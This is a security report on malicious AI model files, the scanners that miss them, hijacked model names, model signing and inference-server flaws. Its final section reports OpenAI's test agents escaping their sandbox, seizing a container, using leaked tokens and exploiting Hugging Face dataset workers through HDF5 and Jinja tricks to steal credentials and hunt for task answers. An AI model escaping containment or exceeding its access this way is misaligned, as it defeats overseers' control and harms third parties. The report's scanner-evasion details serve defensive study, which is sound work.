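Malicious models circulate on hubs. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues reported that their scanner, MalHug, had found 91 malicious models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, along with nine malicious dataset-loading scripts. That is roughly one model in 8,000, not counting any that MalHug missed.

Some attacks work because the scanner and the loader treat the same file differently. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported malicious files in two Hugging Face repositories and named the technique nullifAI. The pickle files were broken, so scanners that required a complete file could fail on them. Python runs pickle instructions in order, so it ran the malicious ones before it reached the damage. Ohayon and colleagues later tested open-source scanners on five malicious files, four of them from this incident. PickleScan and ModelScan each caught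 four, and Fickling caught one.

In *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025), Liu and colleagues systematically searched for such disagreements and called the resulting set of attacks PickleCloak. Machine-learning frameworks open pickle data inside several kinds of archive and compressed file, but scanners don't check all of them. When Qin and colleagues ran ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling on seven such examples, none of the scanners could scan any of them.

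PickleCloak also used functions in popular libraries that can run code but that blocklists had overlooked. Pradhan and colleagues tested 57 files that used such functions. ModelScan caught none, PickleScan caught seven, and ModelTracer, a dynamic scanner, caught 45. Fickling and PyTorch's weights-only loading caught all 57. Both use allowlists, which is consistent with the weakness lying in blocklists.

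Pradhan and colleagues then built their own attack, ShadowPickle, in three variants, and inserted each variant into 1,000 harmless models. They ran five open-source tools on the altered models. Overall, the tools missed the strongest variant in 63% of tests, but their results varied widely. PickleScan and ModelScan caught none of the 1,000 models, weights-only loading caught 39, ModelTracer caught 821 and Fickling caught all of them. However, Fickling also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 harmless models, so it barely distinguished malicious models from harmless ones.

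The paper claims that its malicious models evaded ten scanners and four hubs. Five of the ten were the scanners on Hugging Face, which the researchers tested with only a few uploads because they didn't want to put thousands of malicious models on a public site. All five missed the strongest variant, and only PickleScan flagged the other two variants. Of the four hubs, only Hugging Face scanned the uploads, so getting the models onto the other three didn't require evading a scanner.

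The strongest variant of the attack works only if the victim installs an altered software package as well as the model. A scanner that reads only model files cannot check what else is on the victim's machine, so better rules about pickle would not fully solve this. But needing the extra package makes the attack harder to carry out. Only 31 of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories on Hugging Face came with a file listing packages to install, so a request to install one might make a careful user suspicious.

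### Scans that never finish

Most tests of scanners count correct and incorrect verdicts. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues at eBay (2026) also counted how often a scanner reached a verdict at all. They built 135 kinds of pickle and PyTorch file, 70 malicious and 65 harmless, and ran three open-source scanners on them.

ModelScan reached a verdict on 67 of the 135 kinds, and all 67 verdicts were right, so it would get a perfect score on a test that ignored unfinished scans. But it failed to finish on 48 of the 70 malicious kinds and caught only the other 22, or 31%. If a hub shows no warning when a scan fails, those 48 get through, and if it does show one, it catches them but also flags 20 of the 65 harmless kinds.

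Another scanner, ModelAudit, finished every scan and caught all 70 malicious kinds, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 harmless ones. Fickling could handle fewer formats, and it flagged all 60 malicious and 50 harmless kinds that it could handle. When the researchers combined the tools, counting a warning from any of them, the result was the same as using ModelAudit alone, because the others flagged nothing that ModelAudit had not.

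Hugging Face shows results from five scanners, which are much better than one only if they fail on different files. Lan and colleagues found that ModelAudit and Fickling could make up for ModelScan's unfinished scans, but they raised many more false alarms. The test files were all artificial, however, and the false alarms came from harmless files containing custom objects. The rates therefore apply to unusual files, and ordinary uploads would probably trigger fewer warnings.

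### Newer scanners

SafePickle, the learned classifier that Ohayon and colleagues developed, measures how often each type of pickle instruction occurs in a file and checks whether the mixture resembles that of known malicious files. It does not use function names. Checking a file takes less than a millisecond. The researchers trained and tested it on 727 files from Hugging Face, 79 of them malicious. The best version caught 87.5% of the malicious test files and wrongly flagged about 3% of the harmless ones. Judging by the percentages, the test portion contained only 16 malicious files, of which SafePickle caught 14.

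SafePickle did worse on files from another source. The version trained on the researchers' own files caught 93% of the malicious files in the collection that Kellas and colleagues assembled to test PickleBall, but it wrongly flagged 39% of the harmless ones. An organisation whose models differ from SafePickle's training files should expect results closer to these. SafePickle did detect all nine files that the researchers rebuilt from the PickleCloak work, most of which the older scanners could not process.

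The paper reports a higher F1 score for SafePickle than for PickleBall on that collection, 81.2% against 76.1%. F1 rewards catching malicious files and penalises false alarms. But PickleBall did better than SafePickle on both measures, catching 100% of the malicious files and wrongly blocking about 20% of the harmless ones. If the researchers had scored both tools on the same files in the same way, SafePickle could not have scored higher.

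DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, tries to assess how a file uses a function. It finds the pickle data with the framework's own loader, so both look in the same place. It then works through the pickle instructions. When one would import or call something outside an allowlist, DITTO puts a placeholder on the stack instead and records what the file would do with it. It then discards the routine steps, which cut the record for one malicious Hugging Face file from 258 steps to two. A language model, by default a version of DeepSeek, assesses whether the remaining steps look like the ordinary rebuilding of a model.

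The researchers tested DITTO three times on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. It scanned every file, caught all 92 malicious ones each time, and wrongly flagged an average of 0.7% of the harmless ones. In an earlier part of the same study, PickleScan wrongly flagged 25.4% of the harmless files it could scan. But the test may overstate how well DITTO would detect new attacks. Nine of the 92 malicious files illustrate the blind spots that DITTO's designers set out to fix, and the rest came from the PickleBall collection, whose attacks were already known. The language model also has to read material that the attacker wrote, and an attacker who knew this could try to mislead it.

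Digregorio and colleagues took the dynamic approach with a tool called RE-MOAT. It relies on the observation that models in the same framework make similar demands on a computer. Loading a PyTorch model from disk, for example, involves reading files and reserving memory, but there is no obvious reason for it to contact a remote server. The researchers ran about 1,600 models they assumed were harmless, checked their behaviour, and listed between 4 and 21 expected actions for each framework and phase of use. RE-MOAT then monitors a model's requests to the operating system and reports any that are not on the relevant list.

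The tool has no rules about particular attacks, so the researchers could test it on flaws as though nobody had seen them before. It caught all 31 demonstration attacks, including four that used a Keras weakness that was not yet public. They then ran it on 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face. It flagged 23, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious. Their behaviour included running system commands and giving an attacker remote control.

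This is the strongest evidence in this group of studies because it comes from many real files, but it doesn't establish the miss rate. The researchers inspected the files that RE-MOAT flagged, so they would not have noticed a malicious file that it passed. They also excluded about 12% of the files they had collected, because those needed extra software to run, and they tested only what happens when a file is loaded. RE-MOAT has no defence against a file that detects the monitoring and does nothing malicious until the monitoring stops. The researchers know of no model in circulation that does this, but attackers have had little reason to build one while few people use dynamic scanners.

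RE-MOAT's result on the PickleBall collection depends on which files count as malicious. It made no errors under the researchers' own labels, but under the original labels it missed 21 of 80 malicious files (26.2%). Eighteen of the 21 contained code that did little more than print a message, and the other three could not do any damage as supplied. A tool that looks for damage can reasonably call these files harmless. But a file that runs unexpected code to print a message could have run something worse, so a cautious company would probably want to know about it.

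Labeling errors also affect older results. Qin et al. and Digregorio et al. both found that one of the 84 "malicious" files in the PickleBall collection does nothing malicious, so PickleBall's perfect score on those files included a false alarm.

### False alarms when malicious files are rare

Studies of the same scanner have found very different false-alarm rates. The table gives the share of harmless files that each tool flagged, counting only the files it could scan.

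| Study | ModelScan | PickleScan | Fickling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 4.2% | 25.4% | 99.6% |
| Pradhan and colleagues | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| Lan and colleagues | 0% | not tested | 100% |
| Digregorio and colleagues, own labels | 12.7% | not tested | 42.5% |
| Ohayon and colleagues, own files | 100% | 100% | 14.3% |

The false-alarm rates differ partly because the studies tested different files. Pradhan and colleagues picked harmless models that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged, so PickleScan and ModelScan were almost certain to have low rates. Hugging Face had no scan result for most of the harmless files that Qin and colleagues used in this comparison. The studies also differ in what they count as an alarm. Ohayon and colleagues, for example, counted any issue that ModelScan reported, however minor. A false-alarm rate therefore applies only to the scanner, settings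 and files that were tested, and a company that wants to know its own rate has to measure it on the models it uses.

In the large test of RE-MOAT, 23 of the 77,974 files were known to be malicious, or about one in 3,400. If DITTO scanned the same number of files, caught all 23, and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the rest, it would raise about 546 false alarms, and only about 4% of its warnings would be real. PickleScan, with a false-alarm rate of 25.4%, would raise about 19,800 false alarms, or 860 for every malicious file.

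For half the warnings to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.03%. Of the scanners described here, only RE-MOAT has shown a rate that low on a large sample. The example is rough because DITTO handles only pickle-based files. Its test set also had a larger share of awkward files than a hub would, so its false-alarm rate on ordinary uploads could be lower than 0.7%.

Whether 4% is good enough depends on who receives the warnings. A hub's security team could review all 569 flagged files in about 95 hours, at ten minutes each, which is a reasonable amount of work to find 23 malicious models among nearly 78,000. But a user without the time or skill to investigate a warning would be wrong 24 times out of 25 if they assumed the file was malicious. A scanner like DITTO might therefore be more useful for helping a hub's staff choose which files to review than for labeling files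 for users.

### What a warning changes downstream

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced what developers do with models that already carry a warning. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that a Protect AI database listed in January 2026 as having a security problem.

That figure is Protect AI's own count, and it covers more than malicious models, meaning those that somebody built or altered to cause harm. Protect AI may flag a model as vulnerable because its file uses a feature that an attacker could abuse, even if the publisher used it innocently. The list includes YOLO11 from its developer, Ultralytics, and harmless YOLO files were the main source of the false "unsafe" labels that Qin and colleagues found. Nobody has established how many of the 16,977 would harm a user.

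Nguyen and colleagues searched public code on GitHub for the names of the flagged models and found 3,757 of them (22.1%). These names appeared 21,313 times across 5,040 repositories. The most frequently mentioned was a tiny model that Hugging Face uses for automated testing. Excluding test models, the most mentioned was a classifier that judges whether a text is positive or negative, which had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 repositories. The researchers also found 657 flagged models in web applications hosted on Hugging Face.

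These numbers show that people still use flagged models, but not whether a flag discourages others. Testing that would require comparing a model's use before and after it was flagged, or comparing flagged models with similar unflagged ones. Some developers may have chosen a model before Protect AI flagged it, and others may have looked at the warning and correctly judged it a false alarm.

The researchers also analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 of the projects. In the recurring patterns of code that loaded flagged models, they found no checks on who had made the model or whether anyone had altered it. They counted 553 places where the code loaded a model in a way that could trigger the flagged problem. Of these, 272 used a loading function that, according to the researchers, offers no protection against unsafe pickle files. Another 261 left out a protective setting or switched it off.

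The figure of 261 probably overstates the danger, because recent versions of PyTorch use weights-only loading by default when a program doesn't specify it. The researchers also counted 16 programs that loaded Keras models without setting safe_mode, which is on by default too. Code that switches a protection off is more worrying, as are the 48 places where a developer had agreed to run custom code from a flagged repository.

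Warnings also tend not to carry over to derived models. Developers had built 419 models from 136 of the flagged ones, and only 43 of the 419 were flagged. Of 24 models derived from the text classifier, four had moved to safetensors, and most of the 24 had no scan result. Some of the unflagged models may be safe, because saving new weights in a new file can remove the original problem, but a user who looks only at the derived model's page can't easily tell.

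For ordinary software packages, tools such as pip-audit and Dependabot compare a project's components with lists of known flaws and alert its developers. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models, so the insurer's program can load a flagged model without alerting anyone at the company. The insurer could route all downloads through its own server and block flagged files there. But if it counts "caution" as a flag, and the files it needs resemble the sample that Qin and colleagues examined, the server would refuse about a third of popular pickle files, nearly all of them probably harmless.

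## Checking who made a model and whether it was altered

A scanner examines a file's contents but does not check who uploaded it to the hub. The engineer at the insurance company may choose a model because she trusts its developer, and an attacker can exploit that trust by offering a different model under the developer's name or a similar name.

### The wrong model under a trusted name

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). Within weeks, an account called Open-OSS published a repository with the same model name. The security company HiddenLayer described it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The repository copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added instructions to run a start-up script. On Windows, the script installed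 a program that stole passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The function that fetched this program had a name suggesting it checked file integrity.

The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated, partly because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. The download count is therefore a poor guide to how many people ran the script. The high count may still have attracted users, since someone choosing between two similar names could easily mistake the more popular one for the original. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories with a nearly identical script that another account had uploaded on 24 April, including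 one that used the name DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A campaign that began in September 2026 imitated small test versions of Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026) relays a report by Pluto Security, which found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts. The repositories had more than 32,000 downloads in total, and one accounted for 28,412 of them. It contained no model, only a script that used the victim's server to mine cryptocurrency. The script ran if the user had switched on trust_remote_code, and Hugging Face's scanners did not flag it. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the first accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, and warned that the number of downloads is not the number of infected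 servers.

In both cases, a careful user could have noticed that the account name was wrong, but that doesn't help if the attacker has the right name. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, showed how this can happen on Hugging Face, which identifies a model by its owner's account name followed by the model's name. When an owner deleted an account, anyone could then register its name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes two versions of the problem.

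In the first case, the owner deletes the account and its models disappear. Programs that request them fail until an attacker registers the account name and uploads a malicious model under the old model's name. In the second case, the owner transfers the models to a new account before deleting the old one, perhaps after a company merger. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If an attacker then registers the old account name, the redirect stops and the same programs start downloading the attacker's model, with no interruption to alert anyone.

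The researchers tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that let customers deploy Hugging Face models. Both still offered models whose owners had deleted their accounts. For each service, the researchers registered one of the deleted accounts' names, uploaded a model containing code that gave them remote access, and deployed it. Both times they gained control of the environment that ran the model, though on Vertex AI this was a container with limited access to anything outside it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names anyone could claim.

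Google now checks daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks those models from being deployed. This protects Vertex AI customers but not programs that download models directly from Hugging Face. When Saraf and Balassiano published their findings in September 2025, they said the underlying risk remained.

### Fixing the version and comparing hashes

The easiest protection against a reused name is to pin the model to one exact commit. A commit's identifier is calculated from the repository's contents and history. If an attacker takes over the name and uploads something else, the new repository won't contain the commit the engineer tested, so her download will fail instead of silently fetching the wrong model. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning and, for sensitive systems, keeping a checked copy on the company's own storage. They also suggest searching code for model names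 in unexpected places, such as default settings and comments.

Pinning takes almost no effort, but somebody has to change the pinned version whenever the publisher fixes a flaw. It also doesn't help anyone choose a safe version in the first place. Anyone who had pinned the fake Privacy Filter would have received the same malicious script every time, and the attacker could still have changed the malware that the script fetched from elsewhere. The engineer also still relies on the hub to send the correct files for the commit she requested.

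The engineer can check the files herself by comparing cryptographic hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same fingerprint. If she recorded the fingerprints when she tested the model in March, she can check in June whether the files on her production server are identical.

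Someone downloading a model for the first time needs its correct fingerprint. If the publisher lists the fingerprint on the same page as the model, an intruder who can replace the model can probably replace the fingerprint too. The fingerprint is more useful if it comes from a separate channel, such as the developer's own website.

Hashing is fast for most models. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, timed it on a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 gigabytes of memory. Llama-3.1-8B, at 30 gigabytes, took about one second. Llama-3.1-405B, at 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes, because a model that doesn't fit in memory has to be read from disk. Even so, a company would normally hash a model only once per download.

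### How a publisher signs a model

With a digital signature, the engineer needs to know only who should have published the model, and she can get the fingerprints from the publisher's own signed list. The publisher signs the list with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The engineer still has to confirm whose public key it is.

OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, publishes a format for signing models that consist of many files. It allows several ways of managing keys, including ordinary long-lived keys and certificates issued by a company. It can also use Sigstore, a free signing service originally built for open-source software, which spares publishers from having to store a private key. With Sigstore, signing works like this:

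1. The signing tool calculates a hash for each file in the model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher logs in to an identity provider, such as Google or Microsoft, and receives a token that confirms the login.
3. The tool creates a temporary pair of keys. It sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority, which returns a certificate linking the key to the publisher's identity. The certificate typically expires after about ten minutes.
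4. The tool signs the manifest with the private key, which the publisher never needs again.
5. The tool sends the signature and certificate to a public log, which records them and returns a proof that it has done so.

The tool saves the manifest, signature, certificate and proof in one small file. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, this file sits beside the model's other files, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model.

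According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the engineer verifies the model by giving the tool the folder, the signature file, the signer identity she expects and the identity provider that should have confirmed it. The tool recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest. It then checks the manifest's signature, the identity in the certificate, and the proof that the public log recorded the signing. In tests by Meiklejohn and colleagues, signing added about half a second to the hashing time, and verification added about six milliseconds.

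The proof can be short because the log arranges its entries in a tree. It hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains at the top. To show that an entry is in the tree, the log supplies only the neighbouring hash at each level, which is about 20 hashes for a million entries. The engineer's tool combines these with the entry and checks that the result matches the top hash. If anyone altered or removed an old entry, the top hash would change.

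### Swapped files and stolen accounts

If an intruder at the hub replaces the model's chat template, the new file won't match its hash in the manifest, so verification will fail. If the intruder also edits the manifest, the signature will no longer match it. The intruder could sign the edited manifest under another identity, and that signature would be valid, but the tool would reject it because the engineer specified the publisher's identity. If she had checked only for a valid signature from anyone, she would have accepted the altered model.

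This works only if the publisher signed the chat template. Many publishers sign just the weights or the packaged program, according to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), and people often change the templates and metadata afterwards. The paper's attack uses those unsigned files. The paper notes that signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack entirely. Publishers on open hubs rarely do this because they see templates and configuration as code that users will want to edit.

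An intruder could also restore an older version of the model that the publisher had signed but later replaced because of a flaw. Every hash and signature would be correct, so the engineer still has to know which version she wants and pin it.

The effect of a stolen account depends on which account it is. Getting into a hub account is not hard. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which programs use in place of a password. A thief with a token might be able to upload files under the publisher's name, but could not sign them if the publisher signs with a separate Google login. Users who verify signatures would then reject the files, leaving only those who don't verify them exposed.

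If an attacker steals the login used for signing, any model they sign with it will pass every check. The main protection is then the public log, which records each signing. A publisher who monitors the log would see a signature that nobody at the company had made and could warn users, but the warning would come too late for people who had already run the model. With an ordinary private key and no log, the publisher might never find out about the false signature.

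Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that hubs could act as identity providers, so that publishers sign models automatically when they upload them. This would probably get many more models signed, but a single stolen hub login could then be enough both to upload a model and to sign it. If the certificate identified the publisher only by account name, a person who registered an abandoned name might also be able to sign as its former owner. To prevent this, the hub would need to stop recycling names or give each account a permanent identifier.

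### Records of how a model was built

An attestation is a signed statement about how a publisher made a model's files, which a signature on the files alone doesn't provide. For example, it might record that a particular service ran particular training code on particular data and produced files with particular hashes. Its value depends on who makes it and how easily they could lie.

The SLSA framework (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far users can trust the record of how ordinary software was built. Version 1.0 has three levels for the build, the process that turns source code into a finished program. At level 1, the developer must supply a record of the build, but could have made it up. At level 2, a hosted build service must produce and sign the record, so the developer can't simply edit it afterwards. At level 3, the service must also isolate each build from others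 and keep the signing key out of reach of the developer's build steps, which makes the record much harder to forge.

Meiklejohn and colleagues apply the same scheme to AI by treating training as the build, the training code as the source and the training data as one of the components. The parallel is useful, but a training run is much harder for outsiders to check than a software build. More than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, are reproducible, meaning an independent rebuild gives the same file. Outsiders usually have neither the data nor the money to retrain a large model, and might not get the same weights if they did. The engineer would therefore have to trust the service that signed the record. A high SLSA level also doesn't show that the components are safe, since a level 3 record could accurately describe a model trained on poisoned data.

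A bill of materials is an inventory of what went into a product. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software, both have extensions for AI. A CycloneDX bill can list a model's datasets, architecture, intended uses and software components, along with file hashes and licences. SPDX has separate profiles for AI models and datasets, with fields including training methods, known limitations and whether a dataset contains sensitive personal information. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a company could search its bills of materials to find which of its products use a model trained on it.

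The search will miss any dataset that a publisher left out. Someone who signs a bill of materials takes responsibility for it, but the signature doesn't make the list true or complete. Meiklejohn and colleagues likewise criticize model cards, the descriptions that publishers write for their models, because users have to take them at face value and nothing stops a publisher from lying. Many honest publishers also leave out details of their training data and hardware.

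### Fine-tuned, merged and quantised copies

Even when the original developer signs a model correctly, users often can't verify where their copy came from, because many of them use a modified version. A signature covers only the exact files that were signed. If an insurer fine-tunes a signed model on its claims records, the weights change and the developer's signature no longer applies. The insurer can sign the new files, but its signature doesn't prove that it started from the model it names.

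Adapters and merged models also make a model's origin and integrity harder to check. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering the original files. A system may combine a base model, several adapters and a prompt template only when it runs, so there may never be a finished set of files to sign. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that existing methods for signing by several parties quickly become more complicated as the number of combinations grows. A merged model has weights calculated from those of two or more parent models, each of which may have parents of its own.

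On Hugging Face, publishers can declare a model's parent with a "base model" tag. Nguyen and colleagues used these tags to trace the descendants of flagged models, so they would have missed any whose publisher left the tag out. For *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, Stalnaker (2025) collected 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets to study such relationships, noting that little was known about them.

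Quantised models are a promising case for stronger checks because an outsider can easily repeat the quantisation. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, often about 4 instead of 16, so that a model fits on an ordinary computer. The person who quantises a model is usually not its developer. They can sign the result, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest person could also tamper with the weights and sign those. To link the quantised file to the original, somebody has to repeat the conversion and get the same file.

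Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models, excluding two that had no usable weight file. None of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of them (74.7%), though in some cases the weights were in a different repository. Only 19 model cards gave the version of the quantisation software, and none fully described how the publisher had compiled it.

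The result of 0 out of 198 overstates the problem, because GGUF has no field for compilation settings. Any file would fail that part of the test unless its publisher had described those settings elsewhere. The researchers estimate that someone willing to guess the missing settings could reproduce at least three of the 198 files.

These settings matter because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51. If it rounds after multiplying, it gets 1.51 − 1.51 = 0. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0029. Some processors and compilers combine the two steps in this way and others don't. A difference this small can change which scale quantisation software chooses as the best for a block of weights. Two computers then store different numbers, so their hashes don't match even though neither person did anything wrong.

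The researchers tried to reproduce eight quantised files from four repositories. Using only the information on the model cards, they reproduced one. They then added two missing details, the rounding setting and the precision used for each part of the model. With these they reproduced seven of the eight on an ordinary PC processor and five on an Arm processor. All four repositories belonged to the same publisher, who discloses more than most, so the success rate for other publishers could be lower.

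Developers working on llama.cpp, a common tool for making GGUF files, had already traced the mismatch to this rounding difference and reported a compiler setting that removes it. Liu and Tsai confirmed in a separate test that the setting made the two kinds of processor agree for all four quantisation types they tried. It had no measurable effect on quality in the one model they checked. Verification could become routine for recent models if publishers adopted that setting, recorded their software version and precision choices, and published the calibration file, which records how much each weight matters for typical text. When Liu and Tsai recalculated a calibration file from the same text, the values typically differed by about 0.006%, but this changed 141 of the 335 arrays in the quantised model.

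Current record formats don't require all of this. A draft standard submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force records hashes of the original weights, the quantised file and the quantisation software. The software hash identifies the program, but someone on a different computer can't work out from it how to build an equivalent one. None of the specifications that Liu and Tsai examined requires recording the calibration file as an input.

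Reproducing the file would also miss some attacks. An attacker can design full-precision weights that behave well until somebody quantises them. An honest conversion of those weights produces a harmful model, and repeating the conversion as a check produces the same model.

### Who signs and who checks

Few publishers seem to sign their work when signing is optional and requires them to look after their own keys. Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their commits with a personal key, but research cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of its models used this option. The Python Package Index, which distributes most Python software, once offered a similar option. Few developers used it, many of the signatures could not be verified, and the index eventually dropped it. By contrast, Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, requires signatures, so all of its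 publishers provide them.

Newer methods have removed much of that work. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that Nvidia signs the models in its NGC catalogue in the OpenSSF format. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the signing project and has an interest in its success, says that Google's hub, Kaggle, is adopting the format too.

There is less progress on checking. According to the *Cold-Start* paper, users of signed models still have to arrange verification themselves. One exception is a Sigstore tool, which Red Hat includes in a commercial product, that can verify a model before a company's servers run it. It does this only for workloads that an administrator has labelled, so if the administrator forgets the label, the model isn't checked. None of the recurring code patterns that Nguyen and colleagues studied included provenance verification.

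### The case for signing every model

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that hubs should introduce signing now because attackers are already exploiting the lack of it. They doubt that technical measures can prevent these attacks, since many rely on deceiving people or on problems such as malware that the security profession has never solved. They aim instead to make attacks visible, using an approach based on the system that protects secure websites. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognise websites. Browser makers and certificate companies later set up public logs of all certificates, so that website owners can spot any issued to impostors. A public log of model signatures would help model developers spot impostors in the same way, and let users confirm that they received the same version as everyone else.

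Their second proposal is for a developer to publish a short cryptographic commitment to its list of training items. The developer could later prove whether a particular item was on the list without revealing the others. In their test, creating the commitment for 100 million items took 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds. But a developer could commit to a false list. Proving that the list matches the data used in training would require an auditor with access to that data, specialised hardware, or cryptographic methods that are still far too slow for large models.

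The paper considers three objections: other problems with open models are more urgent, the tools are still changing too fast, and any workable solution would cost too much. Its measurements show that signing, at least, would not cost too much. On the second objection, it argues that hubs can add signing without changing the frameworks people use to build models, which also seems right.

The objection about urgency is harder to dismiss. Signing would work well against reused account names and altered files, provided that users check for the right identity. It would have done much less against the fake Privacy Filter and Qwen2 models, which came from new accounts and didn't alter anyone's files. A user willing to run a script from an account called Open-OSS probably would not have looked for OpenAI's signature. A hub could help by displaying a verified publisher's name prominently, and a company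 could configure its loader to refuse models from anyone not on an approved list. The list would provide much of the protection in that case, but without signatures an attacker could bypass it by taking over a listed name.

Even with a perfectly enforced system, the engineer would still have to decide whom to trust, because a valid signature proves where a model came from but not that it is safe. The people behind Open-OSS could have signed their malware under their own identity, and it would have passed verification. A model would also pass if a reputable developer signed it without knowing that somebody had poisoned its training data. Only tests of the model's behaviour might reveal the resulting backdoor.

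## Hardening the software that stores, loads and serves models

Even if the engineer's weights are harmless and correctly signed, the insurer could lose its claims records through a flaw in the inference server, in a package the server depends on, or in a program that prepares data for it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face through software of this kind. They took credentials, source code and private data, though Hugging Face found no evidence that they altered any public model.

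### Typical flaws and the credentials behind them

vLLM and SGLang are inference servers for large language models, Nvidia's Triton serves many kinds of model, and Ollama and llama.cpp are common on personal computers. If a server doesn't ask for a password, anyone who can reach it can use the model and, depending on the server, may be able to delete or replace it. The simplest control is to let the server accept connections only from its own machine or a private network, and to demand a credential even there.

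A server may split a large model across several processes that exchange messages. If the server packs those messages with pickle, anyone who can connect to that internal channel can run code on the machine, just as the author of a pickle file can. Storing the weights as safetensors doesn't prevent this attack, because it doesn't involve the weights. The server's developers can prevent it by using a message format that holds only data, and the engineer can limit the risk by keeping the channel off any network that outsiders can reach.

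A Python inference server also depends on many other packages, which all run with the server's permissions. Someone who takes over a package maintainer's account can publish a malicious version, and every machine set to install the newest version will run it. A lock file guards against this by listing the exact version and hash of every package, so the installer refuses anything else. The lock file needs the same upkeep as pinning a model to one commit.

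Data-processing workers are programs that open files from strangers to convert, check or preview them. Some dataset formats let a dataset refer to other files or include a template for the worker to fill in, so a dataset can be less passive than it looks. *Hugging Face Hacked* (Chizhik, 2026) argues that anyone who processes outside data this way needs the same controls used on a build server, the machine that compiles and tests new code.

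The credentials on a machine often determine how much damage an attacker can do through a software flaw. In 2026 attackers exploited CVE-2026-39987, a flaw in marimo, a notebook program in which data scientists write and run Python. Clark's *CVE-2026-39987 update* describes attacks that started shortly after the flaw became public, some of which used Hugging Face's app-hosting service, Spaces, to deliver malware. On 10 May, one intruder found two cloud credentials on an exposed notebook machine, obtained a login key from a cloud store of secrets, and copied a database in under an hour. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* relays this account from the security company Sysdig, which thought an AI agent had carried out the steps after entry. If the notebook machine had held no credentials, the intruder would have controlled only that machine and needed another way to reach the database.

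### How a dataset got code onto Hugging Face's machines

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which can issue commands and act on the results, with the usual safety filters switched off. According to OpenAI's incident report, the agents escaped their test environment and searched Hugging Face for the answers to their tasks. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

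The agents worked from a container belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. (A container packages a program with its own view of files and processes, but it may share the underlying operating system with other containers.) The customer was running an application that accepted commands from the internet without authentication, and the agents took full control of the container. Modal says the agents did not compromise its platform or its isolation between customers. This suggests that isolation kept one customer's mistake from spreading to others, though the claim is Modal's own and the agents may not have tried very hard to break through it.

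On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset, all with permission to upload files. Early the next morning, an agent published a dataset designed to extract secrets from Hugging Face's own machines. Hugging Face runs workers that open uploaded datasets and return the first few rows. The dataset used HDF5, a format that lets a file keep some of its data in another file. It pointed to the worker's environment variables, the settings that an operating system passes to a program. The worker returned them as if they were rows of data, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems.

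The worker returned this data three minutes after the upload, without running any of the agents' code. About eleven and a half hours later, the agents also found a way to run code. A dataset's configuration could contain a template in Jinja, the usual language for chat templates, and the worker rendered it with an unrestricted template engine. This let the agents run operating-system commands, eventually on 41 workers.

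Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes both routes as ways to run code. The security company Elastic, summarising Hugging Face's longer timeline of 27 July, describes the HDF5 route as a way to read files, which matches OpenAI's account. The difference matters for defence because software that watches for unexpected programs would probably have missed the first theft, in which the worker only read a file.

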